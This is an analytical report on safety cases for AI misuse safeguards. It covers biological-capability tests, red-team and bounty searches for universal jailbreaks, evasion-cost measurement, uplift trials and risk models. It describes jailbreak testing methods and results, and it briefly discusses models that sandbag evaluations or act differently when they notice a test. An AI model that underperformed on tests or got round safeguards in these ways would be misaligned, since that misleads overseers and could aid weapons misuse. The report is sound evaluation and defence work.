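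Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. It argues, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The general release, Fable 5.1, has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, which offer some protection if this judgement is wrong. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with more permissive safeguards, for vetted users. For these users, Anthropic relies more heavily on its vetting and on the claim that the model lacks the capability, but they are also more likely than the general public to have the expertise that a novel weapon needs. Anthropic changed its definition of the novel-weapons threshold before its August Risk Report, so comparing this claim with earlier ones involves checking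 the threshold as well as the scores.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for High and Critical biological capability, and the company rated both Astra and Sol High. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that they deserve a Critical rating but is not confident, partly because scores on the High-level tests fell slightly while Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. SecureBio's results give OpenAI's rating some support, and because SecureBio tested a variant without safeguards, refusals are unlikely to explain low scores. Outside testing does not rule out sandbagging, though, since a model that underperformed for OpenAI could do the same for SecureBio.

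As the thresholds rise, the proxy tasks have to measure original research, which is harder to test than knowledge of existing methods. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new attempts. In one, the model has to invent methods in computational biology, with accuracy and novelty graded separately. In another, it carries out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. In a third, Bio-Probe, it predicts whether experiments will support a hypothesis, and its predictions are checked against 21 unpublished results from seven academics. OpenAI calls Bio-Probe exploratory, and the test is too small to support an inability argument by itself. If a model answered 14 of 21 yes-or-no questions correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 85%.

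## Measuring the effort needed to get past safeguards

Safeguards rarely stop everyone, so a safeguard argument depends on how much effort it takes to get past them. If someone can get a harmful answer in ten minutes, the safeguards have barely slowed them down, but if it would take 200 hours, they may give up or find it quicker to learn the science from books.

In February 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposed a procedure for checking safeguards. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

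1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers the developer has in mind.
2. List the safeguards, including those that block harmful answers, those that keep attackers from getting access at all, and those that keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, and have outsiders either run the tests or check the developer's own.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.
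5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down the reasons so that others can criticise them.

UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which followed in May, said two pieces were still missing: a way to measure how well safeguards work, and a threshold on that measure for each level of risk. Clymer and colleagues propose using time as the measure, in a paper with three co-authors from the institute.

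### Why refusal rates are weak evidence

Developers often report the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol only 59%. But in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 jailbreaks on Sol for the nonprofit FAR.AI and found none that worked on most of the requests in any field they tested, including cyber security. The two teams used different attacks, and OpenAI's percentage seems to count only refusals by the model itself, although Sol's users also have to get past separate classifiers.

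Refusal rates also change with the style of the test. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tests 15 models against single-message attacks and attacks carried out over a conversation. GPT-5.4 failed in 2.74% of the single-message attacks and 24.68% of the conversations, while Amazon's Nova models did better in conversations than against single messages. A developer could truthfully report whichever figure looked better. Even a low failure rate offers little protection against someone who can keep trying.

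A refusal rate also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Suppose testers try 50 methods on each of 40 requests against two systems, and 40 of the 2,000 attempts succeed on each system, so both have a refusal rate of 98%. In System A, a different method works on each request. In System B, one method works on all 40 requests and the other 49 always fail. If each attempt takes six minutes, a misuser who wants all 40 answers from System A needs about 100 hours, because each request requires a new search. With System B, the misuser finds the method in about two and a half hours and can then use it on the other 39 requests.

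System B has a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) argues that these are the failures that matter most, because a non-expert trying to make a weapon needs the model's help with nearly every step of a long process. The non-expert also needs reliable answers, being unable to check them, and needs more than general knowledge to carry out a laboratory procedure. A universal jailbreak meets all these needs, whereas scattered failures leave gaps that the non-expert cannot fill. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who leads the red team at UK AISI, also distinguishes universal jailbreaks from one-off lapses in which a model produces something toxic.

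The argument is weaker when a single answer could be enough to cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to justify when a small number of requests can lead to significant harm. This could be true of some cyber attacks, and for those a developer would also have to count individual safeguard failures.

### How the evaluation works

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps needed to cause harm. Paid testers then try to get the safeguarded model to fulfil them. The testers can word their messages however they like and take the requests in any order. They can use whatever a misuser could, including other AI models, jailbreaks sold on black markets and a cash budget. They submit the useful parts of the model's answers, taken from any number of conversations, for scoring. They learn the score and can try again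 after a short wait.

A score of 0 means the answer is no help, and 1 means it is as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards. Once a tester scores high enough on a request, they move on to another. The developer needs a scale because jailbreaks often make answers worse, so counting every answer that isn't a refusal as a success would exaggerate how much help attackers get. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Constitutional Classifiers++* using difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of them right, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32% under another.

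For each tester, the evaluation produces an evasion-cost curve, which relates the time spent getting past safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. Two invented testers working on a set of 50 requests might produce these results:

| Hours spent | Requests fulfilled by Tester A | Requests fulfilled by Tester B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 4 | 0 |
| 80 | 9 | 0 |
| 82 | 9 | 48 |

Tester A might find a different way past the safeguards for each answer, while Tester B gets nothing for 80 hours and then finds a universal jailbreak. A misuser who needs four answers would do better with A's approach, and one who needs 40 would do better with B's. The developer therefore can't give a single figure for how many hours the safeguards hold without specifying how many requests the misuser needs answered.

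The developer combines the curves to estimate how long different people would take to get any given number of requests past the safeguards, and extends this estimate beyond the hours that the testers worked. Clymer and colleagues consider this extrapolation difficult. The developer then uses the combined curve to calculate how much the safeguards reduce misuse.

### Why testers get a time penalty instead of a ban

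Many developers ban accounts that keep making suspicious requests. Banning testers would make them spend paid hours opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results would depend heavily on who happened to get caught. Clymer and colleagues therefore switch off bans in the main evaluation. The system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds hours to their recorded time, so they still have a reason to avoid detection.

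A second red team works out how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team cannot try. If getting a new account takes five hours and Tester B would have lost six accounts before finding the jailbreak, the 80 hours become 110. The developer has to run this exercise only once for a given set of identity checks.

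The penalty could overstate the effort required if misusers can easily get more accounts, for instance stolen ones. A developer that depends on bans for much of its total should show how the result changes if getting a new account takes half an hour.

### Four conditions for a cautious result

Clymer and colleagues want any error in the evaluation to make the safeguards look weaker than they are. This requires that the test requests be representative, the tested safeguards be no stronger than the deployed ones, the testers be at least as capable and well rewarded as misusers, and the model behave the same way in testing as in use.

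To make the requests representative, the experts cover each stage of the route to harm in the proportions that a misuser would need. They hide the requests from the staff who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to the test. If real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute safer ones, but it has to show that the safeguards treat both kinds alike. Safeguards can be uneven even within one type of misuse. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, notes that some systems answered certain malicious requests directly, without a jailbreak. An evaluation that omitted those requests would overstate the protection.

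Patches can make it awkward to match the test safeguards to the deployed ones. In the example safety case, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly found jailbreaks, and experts judge that a novice can use only three answers a day. A real misuser would thus get about three useful answers before the next update, while a tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon. The developer therefore also updates the test system after every three fulfilled requests. Whether this change is conservative, as Clymer and colleagues call it, depends on the experts' figure. If a misuser could use ten answers a day, the developer would be patching the test system too often, and the evaluation would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

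Testers need to be skilled and motivated. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them a wage plus a bonus for success, and drop those who do much worse than the rest. They would also open a bounty programme that pays only for fulfilled requests. Nobody on the red team should own shares in the company, because shareholders could gain from a release, which poor testing makes more likely. Testers should know at least as much about the safeguards as the public will.

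However, the claim in the safety case is only that testers are more competent *on average* than novice misusers. A popular model has millions of users, and some of them may be better at jailbreaking than anyone on the red team. Even if these people don't want to cause harm, one of them may publish a jailbreak out of curiosity, and a novice can then use it.

The condition on the model's behaviour has become harder to meet since 2025. Clymer and colleagues argued then that a model was unlikely to fake good behaviour during the evaluation, partly because models did not seem able to do so reliably enough to get through safety testing. Models now notice tests more often. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. A model that refuses more firmly when it suspects a test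 would make the safeguards seem harder to evade than they are, while one that considers the test harmless might comply more readily and make them seem easier to evade. This probably matters less for safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers, so a developer could run the evaluation with and without them to see how much of the protection comes from the model's own refusals.

### Anthropic's classifier tests

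Anthropic ran one of the first large tests of this kind and published the results in January 2025. Sharma and colleagues put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind classifiers that screened both questions and answers. They invited 405 people, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and set ten harmful requests about CBRN weapons. Anthropic estimated that the testers worked more than 3,000 hours in total. No tester got all ten requests answered with even half the detail that an unsafeguarded model would give, and none got more than six answered with similar detail to that model.

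The test was impressive for its time, but the safeguards were a prototype that refused many more requests than later versions did. A version suited to ordinary use increased refusals on Anthropic's chat service by only 0.38 percentage points. In the automated tests the paper reports for that version, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts. The 3,000 hours of testing are therefore evidence about a stricter system than the one a safety case would have to defend. One tester seemed to have succeeded against the prototype, but the company traced the result to an error in how it had connected the classifiers to the model. A misuser could exploit that kind of error too, which is a good reason to test the whole system as users will meet it.

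Anthropic's later tests used eight CBRN requests. Cunningham and colleagues count a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack gets the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unsafeguarded model would give. In the table below, an attack is universal if it gets that much detail on all eight.

| Classifier system | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Time to discovery |
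|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average |
| Production version, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, which refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a trial that December. It had the fewest vulnerabilities per attempt of the four, but the evidence for an improvement is weaker than it looks in the table. If the production version had been no better than the last generation, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The discovery times also cover only the testers who succeeded. Most found nothing, and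 in the evaluation that Clymer and colleagues propose, their curves would stay at zero.

### Tests by the UK government and FAR.AI

UK AISI's experts have been more successful than the bounty hunters. By December 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system for biological misuse, but more than 7 hours to jailbreak another released six months later. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. These figures cover only the time to find a jailbreak that works on most requests, not the time to get a few answers.

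The institute's newest published figure for a named model appears to be for GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives about the same time for OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably from the same test. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the jailbreak, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards, and breaking the version that users received could take more effort or about the same.

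Protection against one kind of misuse is poor evidence of protection against another. Davies presented a comparison in which getting past the safeguards took 5 hours for biological requests but 10 minutes for other harmful content. A model's capability is also a poor guide to its robustness, explaining only about a tenth of the variation across the models that UK AISI compared. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company put into its defences.

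FAR.AI measures the effort needed to get past safeguards in dollars. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 jailbreaks from a large pool they had assembled mostly from public sources, and had experts put together 500 more. They tested all 1,500 on four models and called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five fields.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 by experts | Cost of finding one by random search |
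|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, which stresses that the dollar amounts reflect the use of FAR.AI's own tools and are not market prices. The amounts also depend greatly on the searcher's skill. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random jailbreaks were universal, compared with 46% of the expert ones, so an estimate based on random search would far overstate the cost of evasion for anyone with expert help. Timm and colleagues also left out some of the most powerful methods because these are often more complex and expensive, so a good result shows only that a model withstands fairly accessible attacks.

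FAR.AI reports a cost in the hundreds of dollars, UK AISI reports hours, and Anthropic reports vulnerabilities per attempt, and these measures cannot be converted into one another. Each group also sets its own standard for a "universal" jailbreak, so one that gets seven of eight requests answered could count as universal for FAR.AI but not for Anthropic. A developer that cites several of these results in a safety case should restate them against one standard, or explain why it cannot.

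### What a failed search can establish

The main objection to this kind of evidence is that failing to find a jailbreak does not prove that none exists. The bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's two-stage classifier system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Every system that UK AISI had tested by the end of 2025 also had a universal jailbreak, so a developer would be unwise to claim that its model has none.

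A safety case needs only a lower bound on the effort required, meaning evidence that misusers would probably have to spend at least a certain amount of time or money. A failed search for universal jailbreaks can supply this evidence. If none of 1,000 jailbreaks drawn at random from a pool is universal, then we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in every 1,000 in the pool are, and a person drawing from it would need more than 300 attempts on average to find one. Multiplying the number of attempts by the time or money each one takes gives the lower bound. Timm and colleagues use this general kind of calculation to get their figure for the two strongest models, and note that the true figure could be far higher.

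The same reasoning applies to hours of testing. If testers had the same chance of success in every hour, then finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours would imply, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least 580 hours on average. That assumption is doubtful because people learn as they go, and a tester may be more likely to succeed in the hundredth hour than in the first ten combined. A hundred people who each try for 17 hours are therefore a poor substitute for one person who tries for 1,700, so a developer should report how long its most persistent testers worked as well as the total.

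This reply resolves the objection for an individual misuser but only partly for many. If 20 skilled testers each spend 100 hours and all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of similar people would succeed in that time. That bound is useful for one attacker, but if 1,000 such people tried, as many as 140 might succeed, and any one of them could publish the method for everyone else. The bound holds only while successful jailbreaks stay private or the developer blocks them quickly, which is why Clymer and colleagues continue the evaluation after release.

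Automation makes hours of human effort a less complete measure. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated way of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool might need little time but a lot of money for computing, so a developer needs a bound on both. OpenAI ran automatic searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 for the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one A100 chip. No team of people could search that much by hand. To derive a bound from the search, a reviewer would also need to know how many jailbreaks it found, how quickly they appeared, and how long it ran without success after OpenAI's last fix.

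## Estimating misuse and calculating the remaining risk

Safeguards that take 80 hours to evade might stop someone who would have given up after a few weekends, but they would barely delay someone prepared to work for two years. To turn evasion times into an estimate of harm, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. Besides the evasion-cost curve, the developer has to supply four inputs:

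- the number of attempts at misuse per year
- how long people persist with an attempt
- the average damage from a successful attempt
- the chance of success after a given time, both without the model and with an unsafeguarded version of it

An "attempt" here means a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by the route under study, so an evening spent asking a chatbot about poisons does not count.

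### Attempts, persistence and damage

Catastrophic attacks are so rare that incident records give only a rough idea of how many people attempt them. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk that an individual or very small group, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, makes a virus and starts an epidemic. No terrorist has yet succeeded with an infectious virus, so Righetti looked at comparable events. Past plots involving biological weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million people with science degrees. Plots against US presidents, which Righetti guessed might be about as common, suggested 0.1. Experts and forecasters gave estimates from below 0.01 to 100, though Righetti suspected that some had misread the question.

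From all this, Righetti estimated a 1% chance per year that somebody capable of making such a virus would try to, with a 90% range from 0.1% to 8%. That range may be too narrow, because public records leave out plots that people abandoned or that the police stopped quietly. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that the true rate was above ten a year. Attempts also come in waves, so an average over past decades may not predict next year's rate well. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

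Most people who start will not persist. Righetti estimates that of those willing to put in one month, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. Righetti drew on evidence including old bomb plots and a survey, and roughly checked the estimates against how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The few who persist matter most, because in the survey's median forecasts, people who would keep going for at least a year accounted for 63% of the chance that a science graduate succeeds in making a virus. The least is also known about these people, and the 90% range for the share who would last two years runs from 1% to 20%.

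Damage per success must be an average over all successful attacks, including those that do little damage. Righetti estimates that a released virus has a 20% chance of killing more than 10,000 people, and that it would kill 2.5 million on average if it did, so the expected toll is about 500,000 deaths per release. The 2.5 million figure is based on past natural epidemics, where a few enormous ones account for most of the average. Most of the estimates Righetti compared for the average epidemic are between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so the estimate depends heavily on how the developer treats events for which there is almost no data.

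### Trials with and without AI help

Researchers can measure the chance of success more directly by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet. In these experiments, called uplift trials, "uplift" most commonly means a change in what people can do, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), whereas in a safety case it means an increase in expected harm. A large gain in skill adds little expected harm if hardly anyone wants to misuse it.

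*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and they were taught only safety and an introduction to AI models.

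Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can swing the result when numbers are this small. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but they could still have hindered novices slightly or more than doubled their chances.

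For biology tasks done on a computer, however, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% range 2.6 to 6.9). The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so a more skilful user might have gained more.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the notebooks and chat transcripts from the laboratory trial. It found that chatbots' inability to teach hands-on skill explained only part of the gap. In one core task, 60 people in the AI group asked for materials, and 56 of them had seemed to choose the right ones. The review showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four more used a wrong method, often after bad advice from the models. Of the 29 who had a workable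 plan, 12 succeeded at the hands-on step. This 41% success rate is about twice what the original figures implied. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a developer can't use the trial to argue that a current model would help just as little.

Trials will keep falling behind new models. In a METR post, a member of the trial team notes that four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial (METR, 2026). The post proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between, but only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release if a trial's results are worrying.

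Developers also run faster trials of their own. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, another company's model. The participants did no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. Comparing Beam with a rival's model measures what Beam adds to what people can already get, which suits a limit on added risk, but it can't show how people would do without AI. A developer has to use the same baseline in the trial, the success curve and the risk limit.

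For cyber attacks, the best recent evidence comes from a trial that RAND, a research institute, ran for UK AISI (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The trial gave 157 people three attack exercises, each covering a whole operation. On the easiest, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. Speed is close to the measure the uplift model requires. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI.

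### What expert surveys can fill in

An eight-week trial gives one point on a success curve that has to cover about two years. Developers estimate the rest using judgement. In the survey Righetti used, the median forecast gave a science graduate trying to make a virus without AI a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve.

The laboratory trial offered a rare chance to check such judgements. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that they asked 77 people to predict its result. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, were the most accurate, predicting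 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the size of the gaps between them is uncertain, but further analysis by Parry and colleagues suggests that the ranking is robust.

The same people estimated the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 (at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage). Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* also gave 0.3% a year for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several dangerous capabilities. Other surveys give much higher numbers. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-related weapons and cyber attacks above 10% over five years, or roughly 2% a year, even with practical countermeasures. These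 figures are not directly comparable with the others because the definition of catastrophe included losses above $100 billion. Still, the estimates vary so much that a developer could choose a survey to support almost any conclusion.

Parry and colleagues also asked people how a future trial would change their forecasts of outbreak risk. If the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecast would rise only from 0.3% to 0.7%. The rise may be small partly because the question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, which novices' skills do not affect. The developer should therefore apply a trial result only to attempts by people like the participants.

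### The uplift model

With the inputs in hand, the developer calculates the expected harm per year:

> risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

People persist for different lengths of time, so the developer takes the chance of success at each length, weights it by the share of people who persist that long, and adds up the results. Clymer and colleagues write this as R = aD∫p(t)f(t)dt, where a is the number of attempts, D the damage, p(t) the chance of success after time t, and f(t) the distribution of time invested. Then:

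> uplift = risk with the safeguarded model − risk without the model

Equation 2 in the paper, which calculates the risk without the model, mistakenly uses the success curve for the unsafeguarded model. It should use the separate curve that the paper defines for a world without the model.

Safeguards enter by stretching the success curve. Suppose a misuser makes Q requests a month. With an unsafeguarded model, r requests take r/Q months. With safeguards, the same requests take r/Q months plus E(r), the time spent on evasion. If U is the success curve with the unsafeguarded model and S the curve with the safeguarded one, then:

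> S(r/Q + E(r)) = U(r/Q)

With safeguards, the misuser reaches the same chance of success, but later. If 60 requests take a month of work and another month of evading the safeguards, two months with the safeguarded model give the same chance of success as one month with the unsafeguarded one.

In an invented example, people make 10 attempts a year, and each success does $100 million of damage. Of those who try, 60% spend one month, 30% spend six months and 10% spend 24 months, which averages 4.8 months. Each month spent raises the chance of success by 0.05 percentage points without the model and by 0.2 points with the model but no safeguards. Evading the safeguards takes as long as the work itself, so they halve the 0.2 points to 0.1.

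| | Without the model | Model without safeguards | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success gained per month | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Average chance of success | 0.24% | 0.96% | 0.48% |
| Expected damage per year | $2.4 million | $9.6 million | $4.8 million |

The uplift is $4.8 million minus $2.4 million, or $2.4 million a year. If the risk limit is $3 million a year, the model passes. Without safeguards, the uplift would be $7.2 million and the model would fail. Equation 2 as printed would give an uplift of minus $4.8 million, which would wrongly imply that releasing the model prevents attacks.

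The 10% of people who persist for two years account for half of the risk. If 20% persisted that long and only 50% stopped after a month, the uplift would be $3.55 million and the model would fail.

### How much the answer depends on uncertain inputs

The uplift is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage per success, so an error in either changes the result by the same factor. With 100 attempts a year instead of 10, the uplift is $24 million. With 100 attempts and $1 billion of damage per success, it is $240 million, and with one attempt and $10 million it is $24,000. The ricin figures and the history of epidemics suggest that both inputs could plausibly be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which together produces a 10,000-fold range. By comparison, removing the safeguards only triples the uplift. The result therefore depends mostly on two numbers the developer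 cannot measure, even though it may spend months measuring evasion times.

The trial evidence narrows the range of possible uplift, but not enough to settle whether the developer needs safeguards. In the example, the unsafeguarded model makes success four times as likely, about the ratio that Zhang and colleagues found for accuracy on computer-based tasks. If the ratio were 1.4, as Hong and colleagues estimated for laboratory tasks, the uplift without safeguards would be about $1 million, and the developer would stay within the limit without them. At 2.62, the top of their range, the uplift would be $3.9 million, and the developer would need safeguards to stay within the limit.

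A developer can also underestimate the risk by misreading the word "expected". The uplift model requires the average number of attempts and the average damage, but a person asked for a best guess may give the median, which is as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose that 10 attempts and $100 million are medians, and that the developer is 90% sure each is right to within a factor of ten. If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the expected uplift is about $17 million, because rare high values raise the average far more than low values reduce it. The developer would report $2.4 million and pass, although the expected uplift is almost six times the limit.

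Evasion times also vary between people, so the developer should calculate the risk for each part of the distribution and then take the average. Averaging the times first makes safeguards look better than they are. Suppose half of the misusers need no time to evade the safeguards and the other half need twice as long for evasion as for the work. Evasion still takes as long as the work on average, but the uplift rises from $2.4 million to $4 million.

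### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model:

1. Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The model affects risk only through the time that an attempt takes.
5. Misusers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
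6. They want a fixed number of requests answered per day and gain little from more.

They say some of these are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. This is harder than it sounds, especially for the fixed number of attempts.

People are more likely to try something if they expect it to work. In Righetti's example, someone who thinks a weapon would take a year with a 1% chance of success seems less likely to start than someone who expects a 20% chance after three months. In Righetti's scenario of a highly capable AI, science graduates who could make a virus become twice as likely to try. Aguirre and colleagues found some support for this in cyber security, where AI helped novices most with the opening steps of an attack. They think it may have given people both basic skills and the motivation to carry on.

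In the worked example, two extra attempts a year determine whether the model passes. If people make 10 attempts a year without the model and 12 with it, the uplift is $3.36 million, which is over the limit. If a developer assumes 12 attempts in both cases, intending to be conservative, the uplift falls to $2.88 million and the model passes. It is therefore safer to estimate attempts separately for each case.

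The assumption that AI affects only how long an attempt takes fails in a similar way. An AI model might help someone choose a deadlier weapon or avoid the police. Righetti's estimate for an AI that coaches novices in laboratory work and planning is 14,000 expected deaths a year, rising to 50,000 if the AI also helps discover new viruses. A more dangerous virus would raise the damage per success even if it took as long to make. In the worked example, a 15% increase in the damage from attacks made with the model's help would push the uplift past the limit. The assumption can also make safeguards look weaker than they are, because repeated refusals may lead some people to give up early, but the uplift model counts refusals only as a delay.

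The assumption about identical requests makes the safeguards look more effective than they are. A real misuser could skip the requests that the classifiers guard best, find those answers elsewhere and use the model for the rest. If evasion took more than three times as long as the work, the formula would give the misuser a worse chance of success than someone without the model, and the uplift would be negative. A misuser in that position would stop using the model, so the developer should never let the safeguarded curve fall below the no-model one. Even with that correction, the estimate would not account for people who combine the model with other sources.

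The experts in the example safety case thought a novice could make use of only three answers a day. In the laboratory trial, people with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day. The two figures do not contradict each other, because most of a misuser's prompts would probably be harmless questions or follow-ups, but a developer who uses the lower one to estimate the number of requests should have a reason for choosing it.

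Whether the remaining assumptions hold depends more on the type of attack. Two weeks is a reasonable minimum for growing a virus but not for every cyber attack, and Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats to later work. The assumption that attempts are independent matters less than it seems to, because expected losses can be added together whether or not the attempts are linked. It fails more seriously if one person publishes a method that raises everyone else's chance of success.

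### Is an uncertain model better than none?

Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They advise caution where the safety case is sensitive to the model's details. The objection to using such a model is that a figure such as $2.4 million, compared with a limit of $3 million, looks like a measurement when it is largely a guess. Goemans and colleagues left numbers out of their cyber template for much the same reason.

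Developers cannot quickly learn from experience that an estimate was wrong. In the example, the chance of going ten years without a successful attack is 79% without the model and 62% with the safeguarded model. Ten years without a successful attack would barely help the developer tell the two cases apart, and it has to decide within weeks.

A developer that calls the risk "low" without calculating it, though, still makes assumptions about how many people will attempt misuse and how much harm they would do, and makes those assumptions harder to challenge. Even a very uncertain estimate can be enough for a decision. Righetti's AI coach raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 around the higher figure. A developer with a limit of 10 added deaths a year would not need a narrower range to see that such a model requires safeguards.

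The uplift model is most trustworthy for comparisons in which the unknown numbers cancel out. In the worked example, safeguards remove two-thirds of the added risk whether people make one attempt a year or 100. The unknowns also cancel out if the developer derives its risk limit from a less capable model it already releases, and assumes the same number of attempts and the same damage for both models. A tenfold error in either number then changes the estimate and the limit by the same factor. The developer can then say with some confidence that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one, but not that the old one was safe enough.

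That solution is not available for a fixed limit in dollars or deaths. One response is to compare the limit with an estimate that uses the worst value of every input, but Clymer and colleagues worry that excessive caution amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies for no reason. In the example, the worst case of $240 million requires both attempts and damage to be at the top of their ranges. With the same bell curves as before, there is a 95% chance that the uplift is below about $62 million. That figure is less extreme but still far over the limit.

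The developer can also work backwards to find what would have to be true for the model to pass. In the example, the number of attempts per year multiplied by the damage per success must stay below $1.25 billion. If each success causes $100 million in damage, there can be at most 12 attempts a year. An intelligence agency or a terrorism researcher could judge whether that is believable without knowing anything about classifiers or jailbreaks.

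## Planning for safeguards to fail after release

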